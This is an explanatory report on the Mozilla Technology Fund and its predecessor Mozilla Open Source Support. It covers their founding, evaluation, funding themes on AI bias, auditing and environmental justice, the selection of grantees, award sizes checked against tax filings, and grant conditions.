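# The Mozilla Technology Fund: how it was founded and how it made grants

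## From Mozilla Open Source Support to the Mozilla Technology Fund

The Mozilla Technology Fund (MTF) was a program of the Mozilla Foundation, a US charity. It gave awards of up to $50,000 to open source projects, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share under a recognised licence. Most of the projects dealt with the transparency, bias or auditing of AI systems. The Foundation announced the fund in October 2021 and supported three cohorts of projects, in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *What's Ahead* (Jayasuriya, 2024) put the fund's total awards at more than $1 million by August 2024. Mehan Jayasuriya, a program officer at the Foundation, ran the first cohort and had earlier run much of the fund's predecessor, Mozilla Open Source Support (MOSS). Much of the public record on both programs comes from Jayasuriya and close colleagues, so most figures about them depend on Mozilla's own reporting.

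### Two organisations named Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. *The Mozilla Foundation Achieving Sustainability* (Baker, 2007) dates the Corporation to August 2005. By then Firefox had millions of users and was earning significant revenue from search providers through its built-in search feature. Mitchell Baker, who later chaired Mozilla as a whole, wrote that this income could give Mozilla stability without constant appeals for donations. Over the years, the Foundation built up a staff who knew how to run awards and fellowships. MOSS drew on both the Corporation's income and the Foundation's grantmaking staff.

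Open source projects look for grants because their licences let anyone use the code without paying. A library used in thousands of products can still depend on a few volunteers. In Changelog's *Funding OSS with Mozilla Open Source Support awards*, a 2019 podcast interview, Jayasuriya said that plenty of foundations supported open source, but they usually paid for conferences or for spreading information, and few paid for programming. Governments have since taken more interest. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) describes growing public funding for open source development, with aims that include secure software supply chains and economic growth.

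### How MOSS worked

Baker launched MOSS on 23 October 2015 with an initial $1 million. She had designed it with Gervase Markham, a Mozilla engineer, and Jane Finette, her chief of staff. In the launch post, Mozilla (2015) described a "give back" part of the program for software it relied on, and a "give forward" part for projects that could make the wider open source community more successful. It also promised a part for security. The first goal was to find up to ten projects to fund by 12 December. According to Mozilla's wiki page, *MOSS*, seven projects received awards on 10 December, including the web framework Django and the documentation host Read the Docs.

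These parts became three tracks. Track 1, Foundational Technology, paid for software that Mozilla built into its products or used in its daily work. An applicant needed a "champion", an established member of the Mozilla community who would vouch for the project and later report on whether the money had helped. The rules in Mozilla's *Foundational Technology* allowed awards of $10,000 to $250,000 on this track. Track 2, Mission Partners, opened in 2016 to any open source project that advanced Mozilla's mission, whether or not Mozilla used it. Its first recipients included the Tor anonymity network and Tails, an operating system for people who need to avoid surveillance.

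Track 3, Secure Open Source, also began in 2016, after the Heartbleed bug had shown how badly a flaw in a widely used library could hurt everyone who relied on it. Jayasuriya told Changelog that a large company can offer rewards for bug reports because it has engineers to fix the bugs, while a small volunteer project often has nobody free to do so. Mozilla therefore paid outside contractors to audit the code, and then paid for the repairs. Contractors auditing the image library libjpeg-turbo found two bugs that proved to be faults in the JPEG standard itself.

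On the first two tracks, projects could apply at any time, and a committee met monthly to decide. Successful applicants signed a contract with milestones to meet within 12 months. Most of the money paid for developers' time. The committee wanted projects with users, contributors and some momentum, and it was willing to fund the same project twice. SecureDrop, which whistleblowers use to send documents to newsrooms, received two grants of $250,000.

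Jayasuriya and Gonzalez (2022), in *Executive Summary*, report that the program gave more than $7.8 million to over 140 projects, on an annual budget of roughly $2 million. But in a wiki edit of May 2016, Mozilla (2016) put the budget at around $3 million a year. Spending was lower than either figure. The $7.8 million total averages a little under $1.6 million a year over the five years from late 2015 to late 2020, and in 2018 MOSS gave out only about $970,000, of which $400,000 went to SecureDrop and Tor, according to Mozilla's *MOSS 2018 Year in Review* (2019).

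It was also unclear whether MOSS belonged to the Corporation or the Foundation. It started inside the Corporation, and most of it moved to the Foundation in 2018, when Jayasuriya began running Tracks 1 and 2 day to day. The money still came from a discretionary budget that Baker controlled. Jayasuriya called this a "huge outlier", since the Foundation raised funds specifically for most of its other awards, such as a set in wireless networking funded by the National Science Foundation. In the 2019 interview, Jayasuriya described MOSS as a program "run out of the Mozilla Foundation", but on the program's web page Mozilla calls it a program of the Corporation, which had the final say over awards, with the Foundation administering part of it.

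### The pause in 2020 and the evaluation

On 11 August 2020 the Corporation cut about 250 jobs, a quarter of its workforce according to The Next Web's *Mozilla lays off 250 employees* (2020). In a message to staff and users on Mozilla's blog, Baker blamed the pandemic's effect on revenue and set out a new focus on products. She did not mention MOSS, but on the MOSS page Mozilla attributes the program's "indefinite hiatus" to the 2020 restructuring.

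At the end of that year, Mozilla began evaluating what MOSS had achieved. The public version, *MOSS Program Impact Evaluation (2015-2020) Summary* (Jayasuriya and Gonzalez, 2022), appeared on 4 January 2022. It is described there as an abbreviated text by MOSS staff in partnership with Simply Secure, a design nonprofit that later renamed itself Superbloom. Jessica Gonzalez had been the MOSS grant manager. That people who ran the program helped evaluate it is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. Their criticism is easier to accept because much of it concerns work they had managed.

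Jayasuriya and Gonzalez praise MOSS mainly for funding maintenance, which they write that other funders often cannot or will not support. MOSS paid projects to clear "technical debt", the old shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, and to build documentation and tools that help newcomers contribute. Their examples include p5.js, a JavaScript library for artists and teachers, which reached its first full release with MOSS money, and Osmocom, a set of tools for running your own mobile phone network. They also count it as a gain that 82% of recipients had no other known contact with Mozilla's programs, though it is less flattering that Mozilla had so little other involvement with the projects it funded.

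The criticisms were more specific:

- Mission Partners, the most successful track, had chosen projects in a way that was "largely opportunistic, rather than intentional". Good applications arrived and the committee funded them, but no plan connected one award to the next.
- Differences of culture and process between the Corporation and the Foundation, together with "unclear lines of ownership", made shared control slow and inefficient.
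- Recipients did not feel part of a community and had little idea of what else MOSS funded.
- The dependency track was "struggling". It drew too few applications, could not spend its budget, and supported whichever projects happened to apply instead of the ones Mozilla most needed. Attempts to help projects on which Firefox relied had caused friction with the Corporation's engineers.
- The security track had pioneered a model that other funders copied, but Mozilla had never given it the staff or structure to work professionally.

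Evidence from outside the evaluation supports some of this. The 2018 spending figure is consistent with a program that could not use up its budget. In a June 2019 mailing-list thread, Dinesh and Harihareswara (2019) discussed the public list of MOSS recipients, which was so out of date that Harihareswara added the 2018 names herself from a Mozilla blog post. It is not surprising that recipients had trouble finding out who had received money if outsiders who followed the program closely had the same problem.

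People the evaluators interviewed wanted MOSS to have a clearer purpose and to address "real problems". The COVID-19 Solutions Fund, which Mozilla had opened within MOSS on 31 March 2020, was already a model for this. Mozilla's *MOSS launches COVID-19 Solutions Fund* (2020) offered up to $50,000 to open source projects that responded to the pandemic, whether by designing a ventilator or by countering misinformation in the browser. Mozilla expected recipients to spend the money within three months, and by 30 June it had given away the whole fund and closed it. The dependency track, by contrast, had attracted too few applicants, but few other subjects could create as much demand as a pandemic.

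### What the new fund took over and what it left out

Most of the evaluators' advice in *Recommended Program Improvements* (Jayasuriya and Gonzalez, 2022) has a recognisable counterpart in the Mozilla Technology Fund.

| Recommendation for MOSS | Mozilla Technology Fund |
| --- | --- |
| Either the Foundation or the Corporation should run each fund, with a shared strategy above them | The Foundation ran it |
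| Themes should guide awards to mission-aligned projects | Each call for proposals had one theme |
| A group from across Mozilla should choose the themes, together with past recipients | Themes followed Mozilla's strategy; no sign of a formal role for MOSS recipients |
| Recipients should mentor each other and help with outreach and program design | Projects worked as a cohort for 12 months, with peer mentoring |
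| The Corporation should go on paying for mission-aligned awards | Mozilla has not stated who paid |
| A Corporation team should find a new model for supporting dependencies | Not part of the fund |
| Mozilla should build a professional security audit program, if it continues the audits at all | Not part of the fund |

The theme was the biggest change in how Mozilla gave money. The Mission Partners track considered any open source project that fitted Mozilla's mission, at any time of year, while the new fund invited applications on a single subject for about four weeks. *Our Theory of Change* (Jayasuriya, 2024) describes a theme as an attempt to find an area of open source that lacks money, is technically new, and could benefit from the advice of Mozilla's fellows and staff. Choosing themes this way directly answers the complaint about opportunism, but it also excludes excellent projects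 on other subjects.

A fixed call also made cohorts possible. MOSS recipients started in different months on unrelated work, so they had little reason to meet. Projects that start together on the same subject can compare notes, and the Foundation held monthly online meetings for them, according to *What is the Mozilla Technology Fund?* (Jayasuriya, 2024). It also hoped to gather each cohort in person at least once.

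Responsibility became simpler too, with the Foundation running the fund. The Mozilla Foundation's *2022 Bias and Transparency in AI* lists only one staff member for the first cohort, Jayasuriya, who is identified as a Foundation employee. It lists no Corporation affiliation for any of the four selection committee members. This arrangement went further than the evaluators had proposed. They wanted the Foundation to run the mission-aligned awards while the Corporation paid for them and a group from both sides agreed on the themes.

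The new fund's design left out the dependency and security tracks, two of the three things MOSS had done. The evaluators thought that both kinds of work needed the Corporation's engineers and security experts, whom a Foundation program could not direct. The maintainer of a library inside Firefox, or of a widely used program in need of an audit, could apply to the new fund only if the project also fit the year's theme. On the MOSS page, the Mozilla Technology Fund is the only program Mozilla points readers to for current open source funding.

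The new fund kept several of MOSS's rules. Both programs required a licence approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, gave projects 12 months, and rejected projects that were still only ideas. The new fund did accept slightly less mature projects. MOSS had refused projects without an existing community of users and contributors, whereas the first MTF call, as reposted by the listings site Opportunities for Africans, asked for a working prototype and a core team.

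The cap of $50,000 per award has an obvious precedent in the COVID-19 Solutions Fund, which the evaluators had held up as an example, but this does not show that Mozilla took the figure from there. Mozilla has not cited the COVID fund as the reason for the cap, and $50,000 is a common round number for a small grant. The two programs also differed in other ways, since the COVID fund took applications continuously and grantees were expected to spend the money in three months.

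The MOSS evaluation also does not explain why the new fund was about AI. The "real problems" in its executive summary are COVID, elections, security threats, gaps in products and privacy on the web. The focus on AI more likely came from the Foundation's wider strategy, which by then centred on what it called trustworthy AI. The Foundation had published a separate study on 4 October 2021, *Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Program Evaluation and Impact Narrative* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), which covered its other grants and fellowships from 2016 to mid-2020. One question the Foundation set for that study was how well this work served the goals in its AI "theory of change", its written account of how its activities should lead to better AI.

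### The launch, and who paid

The Foundation announced the new fund on 7 October 2021, three days after the date on that study. It credited both the lessons of MOSS and the fellowships evaluation in its announcement, *Mozilla Technology Fund will provide $300,000 to people and projects* (2021). The first call was for projects that would help watchdogs scrutinise influential AI systems. It closed on 4 November, and applicants could expect an answer within eight weeks, so the work would take place the following year. Mozilla's own pages therefore give two starting dates. Jayasuriya dates the launch to October 2021, while the Mozilla Foundation's *Previous Awards* labels the first cohort 2022.

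The MOSS evaluation's recommendations neatly match the fund's design, but the published dates don't show which shaped the other. The public summary of the evaluation came out in January 2022, three months after the fund's launch, and still referred to "the next iteration of the program" as something to come. Jayasuriya later stated that lessons from the evaluation "informed the founding of MTF", which is plausible because the evaluation had begun almost a year before the launch and the same person worked on both. But the influence could also have run the other way, or in both directions, since someone who had just set up a fund with themes and cohorts might well recommend themes and peer mentoring.

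Mozilla seems never to have formally closed MOSS. According to the readme of Mozilla's *MOSS-Directory (2015-2020)* (2019), which Jayasuriya updated in June 2023, the tracks ran "until late 2020" and the program is on indefinite hiatus. The MOSS page still had the same wording in December 2025. Jayasuriya's 2024 history simply dates MOSS from 2015 to 2020. After five years without a call for applications, the hiatus is effectively a closure.

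It is still unclear who paid for the new fund. The Foundation did not name a source in the launch announcement. Jayasuriya wrote in 2024 that the Corporation had funded MOSS, but did not say the same of the MTF. The Foundation may have used its general income or raised money from donors, as it did for most of its other awards, or the Corporation may have contributed directly. The general income could itself have come from Firefox. The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's Finances* reports that the Foundation receives dividends from the Corporation and about $18 million in trademark fees. The clearest financial difference from MOSS is scale. The first MTF call offered $300,000 in total, while MOSS had a budget of about $2 million a year.

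## How themes were set and projects chosen

In each round of the fund, the Foundation chose a theme, published a call for proposals and took applications for about four weeks. A committee of experts then made the final decisions, and Mozilla announced the cohort some months later.

The round for the 2023 cohort is the best documented. On 6 September 2022 Mozilla (2022) invited applications from open source projects that helped people audit AI systems. Applications closed on 5 October according to that announcement, but on 4 October according to *Applications Invited for Mozilla Technology Fund*, a copy of the full call on the listings site NGOBOX. The committee picked eight projects, which Mozilla named on 3 March 2023 in *Auditing AI* (2023). The next round followed almost the same calendar. Mozilla (2023) opened it on 7 September 2023 and named the ten successful projects the following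 February in *Open Source AI for Environmental Justice* (2024).

| Cohort | Theme | Applications open | Promised reply | Reply due by | Cohort announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Bias and transparency in AI | 7 October to 4 November 2021 | Within eight weeks | 30 December 2021 | By 7 March 2022 |
| 2023 | Auditing tools for AI systems | 6 September to 4 or 5 October 2022 | Within six weeks | 16 November 2022 | 3 March 2023 |
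| 2024 | AI and environmental justice | 7 September to 5 October 2023 | Within six weeks | 16 November 2023 | 5 February 2024 |

The due dates in the table are counted from the last day of each call. Only the latest possible announcement date is certain for the first cohort, because Mozilla introduced it in an undated post inviting readers to meet the teams at MozFest, its annual festival, from 7 March. The 2023 cohort became public 21 weeks after applications closed, and the 2024 cohort more than 17 weeks after.

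Mozilla may have kept its promise despite these gaps. It had promised applicants a reply, which it could send privately long before a press release, and both sides still had to sign a grant agreement. The 2023 projects were due to begin monthly calls in January, two months before the announcement, so the project teams presumably knew by then that they had been chosen. (The following year's call for applications still gave January 2023 as the starting month, apparently a leftover from the earlier text.) Mozilla has not published when it told unsuccessful applicants.

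### Three themes

In 2024 Jayasuriya listed the tests for a theme. Besides a shortage of money, technical novelty and a fit with the expertise of Mozilla's network, they included whether the fund's awards could make an unusually large difference in the area and whether the subject mattered to society beyond the software itself. The list came out after the Foundation had chosen all three themes, so it may be tidier than whatever staff worked from at the time. Mozilla has not published the themes it rejected.

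Mozilla's existing network of experts seems to have mattered most in the choice of the first theme. Jayasuriya's *2022 Funding Theme* starts from the opacity of large AI systems, whose users often cannot find out how a company built a system or what data went into it. That makes oversight difficult, but the same was true of many subjects in AI. Jayasuriya says Mozilla chose this one because several years of grants and fellowships had already given it a group of experts on the subject, and the Foundation wanted "to leverage this network and strengthen its foundation". Jayasuriya says much less about whether other funders were neglecting the area.

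The first call was broad. According to a repost by Opportunities for Africans, Mozilla would consider tools that revealed how consumer products made decisions, utilities that helped developers find bias in their own datasets, and components that explained a system to its users. The resulting cohort included art projects, a creative writing utility, and tools for investigating social media. A year later, Mozilla said this breadth had been deliberate, and it narrowed the second theme to auditing tools, one part of the same field.

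The third theme, environmental justice, was further afield. It holds that poor and marginalised communities should not bear the worst of environmental damage. Jayasuriya called its overlap with AI "a new and emerging field", and it easily passes the test of social importance. Mozilla also had contacts in the area. According to Mozilla's *The Green Screen Coalition Announces Its Catalyst Fund Cohort*, the Foundation helped start that coalition of funders in 2020, and two of the Foundation's fellows, Bogdana Rakova and Lori Regattieri, worked on AI and the environment. Both commented on the draft call, as did people from the Green Web Foundation and the Climate and Land Use Alliance. There is less evidence that the area lacked money. Mozilla described the coalition's own Catalyst Fund as one of the first explicit attempts to support work on climate justice and digital rights together. This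 suggests that few other funders were working in the area, but the claim comes from one of the funders involved.

The first two rounds were for projects that scrutinized AI. The third call was still open to projects that measured or reduced AI's climate impact, but also to projects that used AI, for instance to assess damage from mining, help a community manage a forest or identify climate disinformation. A team that had built a good auditing tool in 2023 could not get funding again the next year to maintain it unless the tool related to the environment. AI Forensics, a group that investigates social media algorithms, received awards in both 2022 and 2023, when the themes were similar enough to allow it.

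### Were audit tools really lacking?

Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and then a Mozilla fellow, strongly influenced the second theme. In February 2022 she launched the Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) project with Mozilla. She defined an audit as an evaluation "with an expectation for accountability". For example, measuring how often a lender's software wrongly rejects women is an evaluation, which becomes an audit when someone can use the result to hold the lender accountable. Raji argued that auditors were working in isolation with scattered tools, many of which helped with measurement but did little for accountability.

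Mozilla planned the project in three phases. Raji's team would first survey and classify the existing tools, then consider how to fill the gaps, including what part Mozilla could play, and finally put one of the solutions into practice. The fund's second round, a call for proposals limited to audit tools, fits this plan well, although Mozilla has not described it as the project's third phase. In the call, Mozilla defined an audit tool as any resource that supports "algorithmic analysis and inspection", from datasets to documentation templates. This definition is nearly identical to the one in the project's glossary.

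When the call launched, Jayasuriya said that Raji and Abeba Birhane, another Mozilla fellow, had helped the Foundation identify auditing tools as a fast-moving but underfunded area. Jayasuriya later said they had also helped design the call.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues later published a survey that could test this judgement, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They began collecting tools in August 2022, a month before the call opened, and had 390 by September 2023. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who did audits or built audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

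Audit tools as such were not scarce. The researchers counted 184 for setting and managing standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 for analysing a system's performance. Almost 78% of all the tools were free and open source. The shortages were at other stages of an audit. Ojewale and colleagues found 43 tools for discovering harms in the first place, 13 for campaigning on the results and only two for communicating them. (A table in the same paper has slightly higher figures for most categories.)

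Unlike the counts, the interviews showed that a tool can exist and still be of little use. There were 42 tools for collecting data, most of them open source. Yet a journalist told the researchers that almost every investigation needed its own custom scraper (a program that copies information from web pages), and that the scrapers kept breaking. Other interviewees had lost access to data when Reddit and Twitter began charging for it. Several wanted longer-term funding for maintenance, which a 12-month award on a theme that changes every year is poorly suited to provide.

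The Foundation was right that auditors lacked tools they needed, but Mozilla's definition of "auditing tools" was too broad to direct the money to the gaps, because it included common kinds of tools as well as rare ones. Judging by their descriptions, two of the eight projects in the 2023 cohort evaluated models and two others produced documentation or checklists, and auditors already had many tools of these kinds. The other four gathered evidence from outside a system, for example from gig workers or rejected tenants, which auditors had complained was seriously difficult. None of the eight was mainly a tool for communicating results.

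The findings of Ojewale and colleagues partly support the theme, but they are not independent evidence, because two of the paper's five authors, Raji and Birhane, had Mozilla affiliations and had helped to choose the theme. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and they acknowledge that searching in English left them with mostly Western tools. On the other hand, their count of 390 tools does little to support the claim that the field was short of them. They also put their dataset online, so others can check how they sorted it.

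### Who could apply

Later rounds kept much the same basic conditions as the first call: a working prototype, a core team and an open source licence. Applicants also had to run the project openly and give its community a role. Mozilla ruled out policy and research projects, though it would consider software that supported such work. This rule probably dates from the first round, because fundsforNGOs, another listings site, reposted it from the 2022 call in a passage that still used the name of the previous year's awards.

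People in any country could apply, with or without an institution behind them, unless the law prevented it. Under the general rules in Mozilla's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Foundation cannot fund anyone under US Treasury sanctions. A group with no legal registration needs a fiscal host, a registered organisation that joins the grant agreement on its behalf. Applications had to be in English, but applicants could use translation software, and reviewers were supposed to judge the idea and overlook the language.

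Mozilla particularly encouraged applications from groups including people from the Global South, people of colour, women, transgender and non-binary people, migrants, and communities displaced by climate change. For the 2024 cohort, it listed the people and areas most affected by climate change first.

Mozilla also made its only important change to the conditions in that round. Because research on AI and environmental justice was at an early stage, it agreed to consider projects that were still ideas if the team had already launched similar projects and built communities around them. Other teams still needed a prototype.

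To see how the rules worked together, suppose three programmers in Nairobi have built a browser extension that records which job advertisements a social network shows to men and which it shows to women. Volunteers already use a rough version.

- In 2021 the team meets the conditions and fits the theme, since the extension exposes possible bias in a consumer product. If the programmers have no registered organisation, they need a fiscal host. If their licence forbids commercial use, they must change it, because the Open Source Initiative does not accept such a restriction.
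- In 2022 they fit even better. One of Mozilla's own examples of an eligible project was a crowdsourcing tool for inspecting an online platform from outside. But if they had asked for money to write a report on discrimination in job advertising, Mozilla would have turned them down for proposing research.
- In 2023 they have no chance with the same extension, however good it has become, because it has nothing to do with the environment. They could propose a new tool that tracks advertisements containing climate disinformation. Even without a prototype, their record with the first extension might be enough.

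A team in Kenya would fall into one of the priority groups, but Mozilla has not published how much weight that carried. One of the five projects in the 2022 cohort was in South Africa. No project in the 2023 cohort had a stated base in the Global South, although the Finnish team behind CrossOver planned to place monitoring devices in several African countries. In the 2024 cohort, three of the ten projects were in Kenya, Paraguay and Uganda, and two more were shared between the United States and either India or Kenya. The change of subject may explain this difference just as well as a preference among the judges would, because the 2024 call dealt with damage that falls heavily on poorer countries.

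### The judges and their ties to Mozilla

Jayasuriya was the only staff member listed for the first cohort and was still speaking for the fund, as a senior program officer, when Mozilla announced the later cohorts. All four judges Mozilla lists for 2022 had a past or present tie to Mozilla. Stefan Baack and Becca Ricks were researchers at the Foundation, and Johann Diedrick was an artist who had previously received one of Mozilla's Creative Media Awards. The list gives Raji's affiliation as Berkeley, but the Mozilla Foundation had called her a Mozilla fellow when it launched the fund.

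Mozilla reported with pride that two of the five funded projects, Algowritten and Fair EVA, had also come out of a MozFest working group on trustworthy AI. Since 2020 the Foundation had used this group to develop volunteers' ideas and then look for places for them in its other programs, so an award from the fund was the kind of outcome it hoped for.

Mozilla had reasonable grounds for relying on people it knew. A $50,000 award doesn't buy much expert advice, and fellows who already understand the subject can offer it as mentors. Few people are qualified to judge a narrow technical field, so wherever a funder looks for judges, most will know some of the applicants. The working group's projects may also have been stronger candidates because their teams had already had time to develop the prototype the call required. But the need for good mentors doesn't explain why all four judges had to come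 from the same circle. One or two judges with no connection to Mozilla would have made the awards to Algowritten and Fair EVA easier to defend, without weakening the mentoring much.

The later rounds are harder to assess because Mozilla does not appear to have published the members of either selection committee. It set up a public repository to list the fund's awardees and committee members and promised to update it with each new set of awards. But the repository's 2024 file only describes the theme, and neither of the later cohort announcements names a judge. Mozilla was more open about other programs at the time. It introduced the judges of a sister program in *Meet the 2023 Creative Media Awards Judges* and those for its senior fellowships in 2024.

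Mozilla does not seem to have published the number of applications for any of the three rounds, so we cannot calculate a success rate or compare the chances of insiders and outsiders. Mozilla's *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced datasets for the public good* (2023) reports that the Data Futures Lab, a sister program, received about 105 applications from 31 countries for five places.

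Mozilla's general rules for awards require reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements but contain no rule on conflicts of interest. The Foundation may well have had an internal one, but without a public rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a judge who had advised an applicant, or worked with one at MozFest, had to step aside.

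## The money, the grant terms and the year of support

The fund capped each award at $50,000. The Foundation announced a total pool of $300,000 for each of the three rounds, enough for six awards at the maximum, but it did not make exactly six awards in any round.

| Cohort | Announced pool | Number of awards | Size of each award | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $300,000 | 5 | Up to $50,000 | At most $250,000 |
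| 2023 | $300,000 | 8 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 2024 | $300,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| All three | $900,000 | 23 | | At most $1.15 million |

Jayasuriya gives the award sizes for 2023 and 2024 and an overall figure of more than $1 million, which agrees with the sum in the table. The 23 awards went to 22 projects because AI Forensics received two.

The Foundation exceeded its announced pool by a third in 2023 and by two-thirds in 2024, and it has not explained why. In August 2024 Jayasuriya gave the annual pool as $300,000 to $500,000, which is closer to what the Foundation had spent than to what it had announced. The call for the 2024 cohort suggested about six places, but there were ten.

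### What the tax filings confirm

US charities report their grants each year on a tax return called Form 990, which allows a partial check on these figures. The Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), for the 2021 tax year, attributes $233,390 in grants to the Mozilla Technology Fund. Two European organisations received $43,850 and $39,540, and three individuals in Europe received $150,000 between them. The public copy omits the recipients' names, but there were five recipients, the same as the number of projects in the first cohort. If the grants went to those projects, each of the three individuals must have received $50,000, the maximum award.

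The match is imperfect because the first cohort included a project in South Africa, while all five recipients in the filing are in Europe. A European team member or fiscal host may have signed for the South African project. If the match is right, the first cohort cost about $17,000 less than the maximum in the table, and all three cohorts together cost about $1.13 million. The total would be higher if the Foundation paid the two organisations more in a later year.

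Mozilla promised its first applicants an answer by 30 December 2021. The Foundation had probably chosen the projects by the end of that month, since its return for 2021 includes the awards.

There is less evidence for the later cohorts. Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data, itemises six of the Foundation's 41 grants to US organisations in 2023. Two were for $50,000 each. Carnegie Mellon University received one for Zeno, a tool for evaluating machine learning models, and Code for Science and Society received the other for REAL ML, which helps researchers describe the limitations of their work. Neither entry mentions the fund, but both grants fit the 2023 cohort in size and subject.

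The 2024 data contain no such match. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, another profile built from tax returns, counts 18 grants to US organisations that year. Only two were for $50,000, and they paid for an AI policy tracker and a meeting on openness in AI. This doesn't contradict Mozilla's figure of ten awards, because Grantable's count excludes individuals and recipients abroad. The Foundation may also have reported some of the awards in its 2023 return, since the call closed that year. But Mozilla is the only source for the third cohort's $500,000.

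Mozilla spent $6.4 million on grants and fellowships in 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. The fund's eight awards that year made up about 6% of that amount.

Unless a donor gave money specifically for the fund, much of its money probably came indirectly from Firefox. According to the filings, the Corporation paid the Foundation $19.9 million in trademark fees in 2021, about 65% of the $30.7 million in revenue that ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* gives for that year.

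MOSS gave away $7.8 million, an average of about $56,000 per project. An MTF award was nearly as large, but its ceiling applied to every project, whereas a strong project could get far more than the average from MOSS, as SecureDrop did. US consumer prices also rose by about a fifth between 2018 and 2023, so the later awards bought less. Even MTF's largest cohort cost only a quarter of the roughly $2 million a year budgeted for MOSS.

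### Rules for every Mozilla award

Most of the published conditions are in Mozilla's FAQ for all its awards, and the fund's own calls added only a few. Under those general rules, Mozilla had no obligation to an applicant until both sides had signed a grant agreement. Each application named one person or organisation as the applicant, who became responsible for the work and the money.

If three friends build a tool and only one of them signs the grant agreement, that person is responsible to Mozilla for the whole $50,000, even if the other two lose interest after a month. Such cases may have been common, since three of the first five awards apparently went to individuals.

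The agreement required recipients to release code under an open source licence and other material, such as documentation, under a Creative Commons licence. Applicants could explain any concerns about open-sourcing their work in the application, and Mozilla promised to consider them. This was little help with code, because the Mozilla Technology Fund accepted only open source projects, but it might have helped a team whose dataset contained personal information from volunteers.

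Mozilla distinguishes project support, which pays for agreed goals and milestones, from general operating support, which a charity can spend on its day-to-day work as it sees fit. The grants for Zeno and REAL ML were project support. Pay for staff, contractors and consultants counted as a direct cost if they worked on the project, so a team could budget nearly all its award for pay.

Indirect costs are those an organisation would have even without the project, such as rent and accounting. Mozilla allowed only some applicants to include them. The FAQ gives no percentage and refers to a separate Indirect Cost Policy. A university that adds 50% to a project's direct costs would use about $16,700 of a $50,000 award for overhead, compared with about $4,500 if it adds 10%.

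Recipients could not spend the money on political campaigns, lobbying, religious proselytising, promoting violence, or private gain beyond reasonable pay. The lobbying ban is the most likely to affect people who audit AI. A team could use its award to collect and publish evidence that a delivery company's software underpays some couriers, but not to lobby legislators for a law against this.

The most elaborate rule covers equipment. When an individual or an organisation without tax-exempt status buys a single item for more than $5,000, they must usually donate it to a suitable charity at the end of the project, and Mozilla can reject their choice of charity. They need Mozilla's permission to keep the item. Mozilla typically gives it if they promise to use the item only for similar work, or if they show that the award paid only for the share of the cost that belongs to the grant period. For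 example, a team that buys an $8,000 server expected to last four years has a good case for keeping it if the team charges $2,000 to the award for the grant year and pays the rest itself. Teams that rent computing power instead of buying a server avoid the rule.

Mozilla kept all these rules in a later version of the FAQ, which also covers fellowships.

### Conditions of the fund itself

The fund's calls for applications added a $50,000 ceiling, a 12-month term and a requirement that the project itself be open source. The call for the 2023 cohort, as reposted by Opportunities for Africans, also required applicants to be legally able to receive a grant from a US charity. Mozilla expected the successful teams to join monthly cohort calls.

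The Mozilla Foundation states in its return for 2021 that its agreements with individuals and companies describe the work they must do. Agreements with foreign organisations generally restrict the money to a specific charitable project, and the recipient must keep records and report on how it used the funds.

It is less clear how often the fund's recipients had to report, and in how much detail. Mozilla asked for a brief final report through its online grants system for a different program, the Infrastructure Fund. It may well have asked Technology Fund recipients for something similar, though a team in regular contact with staff would have had less need to put everything in writing.

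Mozilla does not seem to have published a payment schedule. The 2021 return lists what look like three full awards of $50,000, entered before the 2022 projects had properly begun. These entries don't establish that the Foundation paid in advance, because Mozilla uses accrual accounting, which lets an organisation record a grant when it commits the money. The teams may still have received it in instalments. The schedule could matter as much to a small team as the amount. If a funder holds back a third of the money until the final report, someone has to work unpaid for several months or find the money elsewhere.

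### Twelve months with a cohort

Besides the money, each team got a year of contact with the rest of its cohort and with Mozilla fellows and staff working on the same subject. Mozilla also lists help with publicity in its general description of the support, and the mix of support was supposed to vary with each cohort's needs.

The calls took little of the teams' time. If two members of a team attend a 90-minute call each month, they spend 36 hours on calls in a year, or about one working week for one person. The Foundation probably did not deduct the cost of the advice from the awards, since it paid its fellows separately.

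The value of the mentoring is harder to judge. A fellow who knows which journalists need a tool, or which platform is about to cut off access to its data, could save a team months of wasted work. But a busy fellow may have time for only one conversation all year. Mozilla has not published how many hours its mentors gave, or whether each team had its own mentor.

Jayasuriya describes the in-person meeting as an aim, ideally combined with a larger Mozilla event such as MozFest. That makes sense, because the teams could then meet possible users and funders as well as each other. The meeting was the most expensive part of the year for anyone far away, and it is unclear from the published terms whether Mozilla paid for travel or teams had to cover it from their awards.

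### What $50,000 buys

In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation paid five of its own fellows in the United States $336,122, an average of about $67,000 each. A Technology Fund award for a whole team was about a quarter less than that average.

Suppose a team of three pays $5,000 to its fiscal host, $3,000 for web hosting and computing, and $2,000 for one trip to meet the cohort. That leaves $40,000 for the team's time. How much time this buys depends almost entirely on where the team lives. In the table below, the top and bottom figures for a developer's yearly cost, including taxes and benefits, are assumptions, and the middle one is the average payment to a US fellow.

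| Yearly cost of one developer | Full-time work that $40,000 buys | The same work spread over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 | 3.2 months | 1.3 days a week |
| $67,000 | 7.2 months | 3 days a week |
| $30,000 | 16 months | One full-time developer and another for 1.7 days a week |

At the highest developer cost, the award pays for each of the three members to work on the project slightly less than half a day a week. At the lowest, it pays for a tiny staff for a year. Because Mozilla set a single award ceiling for the whole world, teams in countries where developers cost less could get up to five times as much working time. The fiscal host's fee matters much less. Without it, the team with the $150,000 developer would gain about 12 days.

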